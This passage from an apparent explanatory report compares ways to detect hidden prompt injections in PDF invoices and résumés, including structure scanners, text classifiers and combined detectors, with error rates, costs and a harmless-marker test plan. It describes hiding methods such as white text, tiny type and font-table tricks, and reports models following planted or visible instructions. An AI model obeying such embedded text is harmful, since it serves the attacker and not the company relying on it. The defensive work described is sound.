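**1 − (1 − 1/200)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 53 per cent**

so about half of all honest invoices would appear to contain a hidden word.

The hiring platform hireEZ uses a model to make a more flexible comparison. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model, which can process images, receives the rendered pages and the extracted text. It looks for extracted text that does not appear on the pages and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. This can catch false claims as well as commands. The model sometimes flags visible text as hidden, especially in long documents, but the researchers estimate that 92.7 per cent of its alarms were correct. A model used in this way also has to read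 the hidden text, and Barach points out that it might follow instructions in it.

### Inspecting the file's structure

Liu and Ming built a scanner that reads a PDF's drawing commands, layers and fonts without rendering the page. It flags anything that could make the extracted text differ from the text visible on the page. It would flag "marigold" because of the command that sets the colour to white, regardless of the word, so it can flag a hidden false approval date as easily as a hidden command to an AI tool.

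The scanner flagged all 25 of the researchers' test files, one for each of their mechanisms. This is a weak test of detection, because they had written each rule to catch the corresponding file. They also tried the scanner on seven samples from an open-source toolkit for PDF injection, and it flagged five. The other two used metadata and zero-width characters, which it doesn't check for. The toolkit's own scanner flagged only six of the 25 mechanisms.

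To estimate how often their scanner raises false alarms, Liu and Ming ran it on two collections of public PDFs. The table shows the share of files with a high-confidence finding, meaning a close match to one of the known mechanisms.

| Type of finding | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 0.28% | 0.04% |
| Text changed through a font table or replacement text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
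| Misleading reading order | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty fonts | 0.24% | 6.81% |

Including lower-confidence findings raises the rate for hidden text on the web to 0.48 per cent. These are false-alarm rates only if the files were harmless. Liu and Ming checked a sample of the font findings by hand and found no attacks, but a few of the hidden-text findings could be real attacks.

A scanner like this finds only what its rules describe, so a new way of hiding text may get past it until someone adds a rule for it. It also can't determine why text is hidden. The invisible words behind a legitimate scan can be hidden with the same command as an attacker's sentence, so a company that receives many scanned invoices may see more alarms than the table suggests.

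Liu and Ming treat the discovery of hidden text as a reason to compare the visible page with the extracted text, not to reject the file. Some products, such as OpenDataLoader, have built-in filters that delete hidden passages automatically. This saves work, but the filters cover only some hiding methods. If one deletes the invisible text behind a scanned bill, the model may receive no text at all.

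### Classifying the extracted text

PromptGuard, from Meta, is a small language model trained on examples of prompt injection and harmless text. It takes a passage and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the company using it treats anything above a chosen threshold as an attack. It is fast and works with any file format, but it receives only the text, not the page, so the score depends on wording alone.

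*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested PromptGuard on the extracted text of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions. PromptGuard caught about 245 of them (a recall of 0.252). It also wrongly flagged about 40 of 1,946 harmless files, based on the other scores in the paper.

PromptGuard did even worse on real résumés. Zhang and colleagues found that it caught five of the 100 that had hidden text. In most of the 100, the hidden text contained false facts, which read like any other part of a résumé. Another detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 harmless résumés.

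Contracts are a closer match for business paperwork. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, added instructions for AI reviewers to real contracts and tested eleven classifiers. Four wrongly flagged between 61 and 92 per cent of the unmodified contracts in the researchers' collection. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged only 1 per cent, but with its threshold set to allow that rate of false alarms, it caught less than a quarter of the attacks.

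Part of the difficulty is length. These classifiers read a long document in chunks, and Heimann and colleagues counted a contract as flagged if any chunk was. If each harmless chunk had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a contract of 13 chunks, the median in their data, would have a chance of

**1 − (1 − 0.005)¹³ ≈ 6 per cent**

Ordinary text around an instruction can also mask it. One classifier recognised three of the four bluntest instructions on their own, but flagged only 2 per cent of the contracts that contained them. Both problems should be smaller in a one-page invoice.

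None of the classifiers could reliably detect a false statement that lawyers had reviewed and approved the relevant terms, which is much like a false approval on an invoice. Claude models given a careful explanation of what to look for detected some of these statements, and were also much better than the classifiers at finding instructions. The best-value setup used the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen every chunk and the stronger Opus 4.8 to check whatever Haiku flagged. It caught 90 per cent of the instructions in the researchers' own contracts with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus 4.8 for everything.

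A classifier's score on a public benchmark may not predict how well it will do on invoices. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, each with its threshold set to allow false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark that includes e-mails and tables, but only 2.1 per cent of those in AgentDojo, which consists of data that agents receive from their tools. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA. The larger PromptGuard 2 caught 10.4 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA and 69.4 per cent in AgentDojo.

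### Combining structure and text

Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector uses both kinds of evidence. It counts features of the PDF's commands, such as white letters, tiny type and text placed off the page, and combines these counts with features of the extracted wording. A program learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature, then estimates the probability that a new file contains an injection.

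The researchers generated 29,322 PDFs to train and test the detector, using templates that included invoices and receipts. Many of the harmless files were "confounders", made from the same base documents as the injected files so that the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising how a file had been produced. They set aside 2,919 files for the final test and kept all versions of a base document in the same set.

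| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 973 files with hidden instructions | 971 | 2 |
| 1,946 other files | 78 | 1,868 |

The false-alarm rate was therefore 4 per cent (78 ÷ 1,946) overall. On a subset with only the injected files and their 973 confounders, the detector was right 95.9 per cent of the time, which means it made about 80 errors there, compared with 80 in the whole test. Nearly all the false alarms must therefore have been on confounders, at a rate of about 8 per cent, with almost none on the other harmless files. The rate on real invoices would depend on how many of them resemble the confounders.

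A simpler model that looked only at the words made no errors at all, but the researchers rejected it as evidence. It used a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives each word in a document a weight:

**weight = times the word appears in the document × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)**

The program that made the injected files put a fixed marker around every hidden message, so the model could get a perfect score by learning to spot the marker. When the researchers checked which words most influenced its predictions, they found pieces of the marker and other artificial phrases that a real attacker would have no reason to include.

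The researchers removed the known markers from the text before training their combined detector. They also retrained it with the labels "injected" and "harmless" assigned at random, and it did no better than guessing. That result makes some errors in the experiment less likely, but it can't rule out another shortcut like the markers, because a detector that relied on one would also fail when the labels no longer matched it.

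The test files also limit what the result can show about real invoices, because they were one-page synthetic documents and the same program inserted all the hidden instructions. The researchers did not test scanned bills or attackers who adapt to the detector. When they left whole types of attack out of the training data, the detector still handled several of these types well. For one of them, though, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42.4 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

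The faster of hireEZ's two detectors also combines structure and wording, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on real résumés. Its first stage applies fixed rules, one of which measures how close the colour of the text is to the background:

**distance = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²)**

R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. White on white has a distance of 0, and black on white about 442. The rules also flag tiny type and text that leaves almost no ink on the rendered page. About 2 per cent of résumés go on to the second stage, where a language model checks only the suspicious passages for attempts at manipulation.

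The researchers estimate that 86.1 per cent of this detector's alarms were correct. It mistakenly flagged some decorative text that matched the background. The researchers also checked 100 résumés that both this detector and the image-based detector had flagged, and all 100 were correctly flagged.

It is harder to know how much the two detectors missed. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither had flagged and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, up to 3 per cent of the unflagged résumés could still contain hidden text. That would be about 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the detectors had correctly found.

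### How many alarms to expect

Even a low false-alarm rate can swamp a company if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 invoices contain malicious hidden text. A detector with a 4 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 4,000 honest invoices along with the 10 malicious ones, so only one alarm in 400 would be real. In general,

**share of alarms that are real = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))**

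where r is the detector's recall, p is the share of invoices that are malicious and f is the false-alarm rate. If one invoice in 100 were malicious, close to the rate of hidden text in résumés, the same detector would be right about one time in five.

The next table applies four measured false-alarm rates to the 100,000 invoices and assumes that a proper check takes three minutes.

| Detector | Files used to measure the rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Hours of checking |
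|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian's combined detector | Synthetic PDFs | 4% | 4,000 | 200 |
| Liu and Ming's scanner, hidden text only | PDFs from the web | 0.28% | 280 | 14 |
| hireEZ's faster detector | Résumés | 0.18% | 180 | 9 |
| PhantomLint | Academic papers | 0.092% | 92 | 4.6 |

The hireEZ rate comes from Zhang and colleagues' estimate of about 110 false alarms among 61,300 harmless résumés. A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, doesn't carry over from one setting to another. The 86.1 per cent precision on résumés would fall to about 5 per cent on these invoices, even if the detector worked just as well.

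The rates in the table can't be used to rank the detectors, because each was measured on different documents and none measures how many of the 10 malicious invoices a detector would catch. PhantomLint has the fewest false alarms partly because it looks only for certain phrases. Its rate is also based on only three alarms, so the true rate could be nearly three times as high. A company that used Liu and Ming's scanner to look for changed totals as well as hidden text could expect up to 460 more alarms.

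### Processing time

Speed also affects which checks a company can run on every invoice. On the academic papers, Liu and Ming's scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per file on average. Rendering the pages and running OCR with common open-source tools took more than 20 seconds on the same computer. At those speeds, 100,000 files would take about eight hours with the scanner and 23 days with OCR. Most invoices are much shorter than academic papers, so both methods should be faster on them.

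PhantomLint runs OCR only on suspicious areas, but it still averaged 68 seconds per conference paper. The two hireEZ detectors ran on the same résumés. The faster one took 1.35 seconds and cost about $0.0001 per file, while the image-based one took about 25 seconds and cost $0.0134. PhantomLint's time is not directly comparable with these two because Murray ran it on a 2021 laptop.

A company can save time by running a fast check on every invoice and a slow one only on those it flags. If the scanner flagged 290 of the 100,000 invoices, running OCR on those at 20 seconds each would take about an hour and a half. Staff could also use the OCR results to dismiss some of the false alarms, for example when the invisible words behind a scan match the picture. But this approach would miss any hidden text in invoices the scanner didn't flag, because OCR would never run on them.

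### Reading only the page image

Instead of looking for hidden text, a company can ignore the text layer and give the model only page images or the text that OCR finds in them, as Thomson Reuters says its legal assistant does. This also keeps out false totals planted in a font table.

The protection works only while the software uses images, and Gemini's web chat apparently stopped doing so for a 120-page file. The method also loses some accuracy. A company may still want to run a scanner to learn which suppliers are sending hidden text.

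Visible instructions can still work after hidden text is removed. In one test, *Render Before Reading* (2026) used an ordinary-looking invoice with a visible request at the bottom. The request worked on all four models when they received the invoice as text, and on three of the four when they received it as an image.

PhantomLint and the scanner by Liu and Ming aren't meant to catch visible instructions either. A text classifier might catch them, but only from their wording. Barach's filters, which check both formatting and wording, caught 94.4 per cent of the doctored résumés in a small synthetic test. The instruction was visible in every résumé they missed. An attacker who leaves an instruction visible gives the software one less sign to look for. A clerk might read it, but that risk may be low on an invoice with a page of small print.

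### Testing a system with a harmless marker

The dummy invoice with three hidden words, one white, one tiny and one off the page, can also test a company's filters. The tester needs to see the text both straight after extraction and in the final prompt sent to the model.

| Where the hidden word appears | What this means |
|---|---|
| In the extracted text and in the prompt | The filter missed it |
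| In the extracted text but not in the prompt | The filter or a later step removed it |
| In neither | Extraction left it out, so the filter has not been tested |

The hidden words should appear nowhere else in the company's documents. The company should also submit the same invoice without them. If the clean invoice also sets off an alarm, the company can't tell whether the hidden words triggered the alarm on the other one. Heimann and colleagues compared each doctored contract with its original because the classifiers' scores depended far more on the contract than on the added text.

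A single word is not enough to test every detector. PhantomLint and PromptGuard look for suspicious wording, so they are unlikely to flag "marigold". A second dummy invoice could contain a harmless hidden instruction, such as a request to end the summary with that word. A third could contain a harmless hidden false statement, such as a claim that the supplier's warehouse has a green door. If the system blocks the instruction but the summary mentions the green door, false statements can still get through.

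The company should also try an honest scanned invoice, to check that the filter doesn't delete the words the model needs. Running the filter on past invoices gives an estimate of its false-alarm rate. If it raises no alarms on n harmless invoices, the true rate is probably below

**3 ÷ n**

so a clean result on 1,000 invoices is still compatible with 300 false alarms in 100,000.

Software updates can change the results without notice. Liu and Ming made a four-page test file that produced a different set of extracted words in each of the 16 PDF readers they studied. A company could submit a file like that every month and repeat the other tests whenever the output changes.
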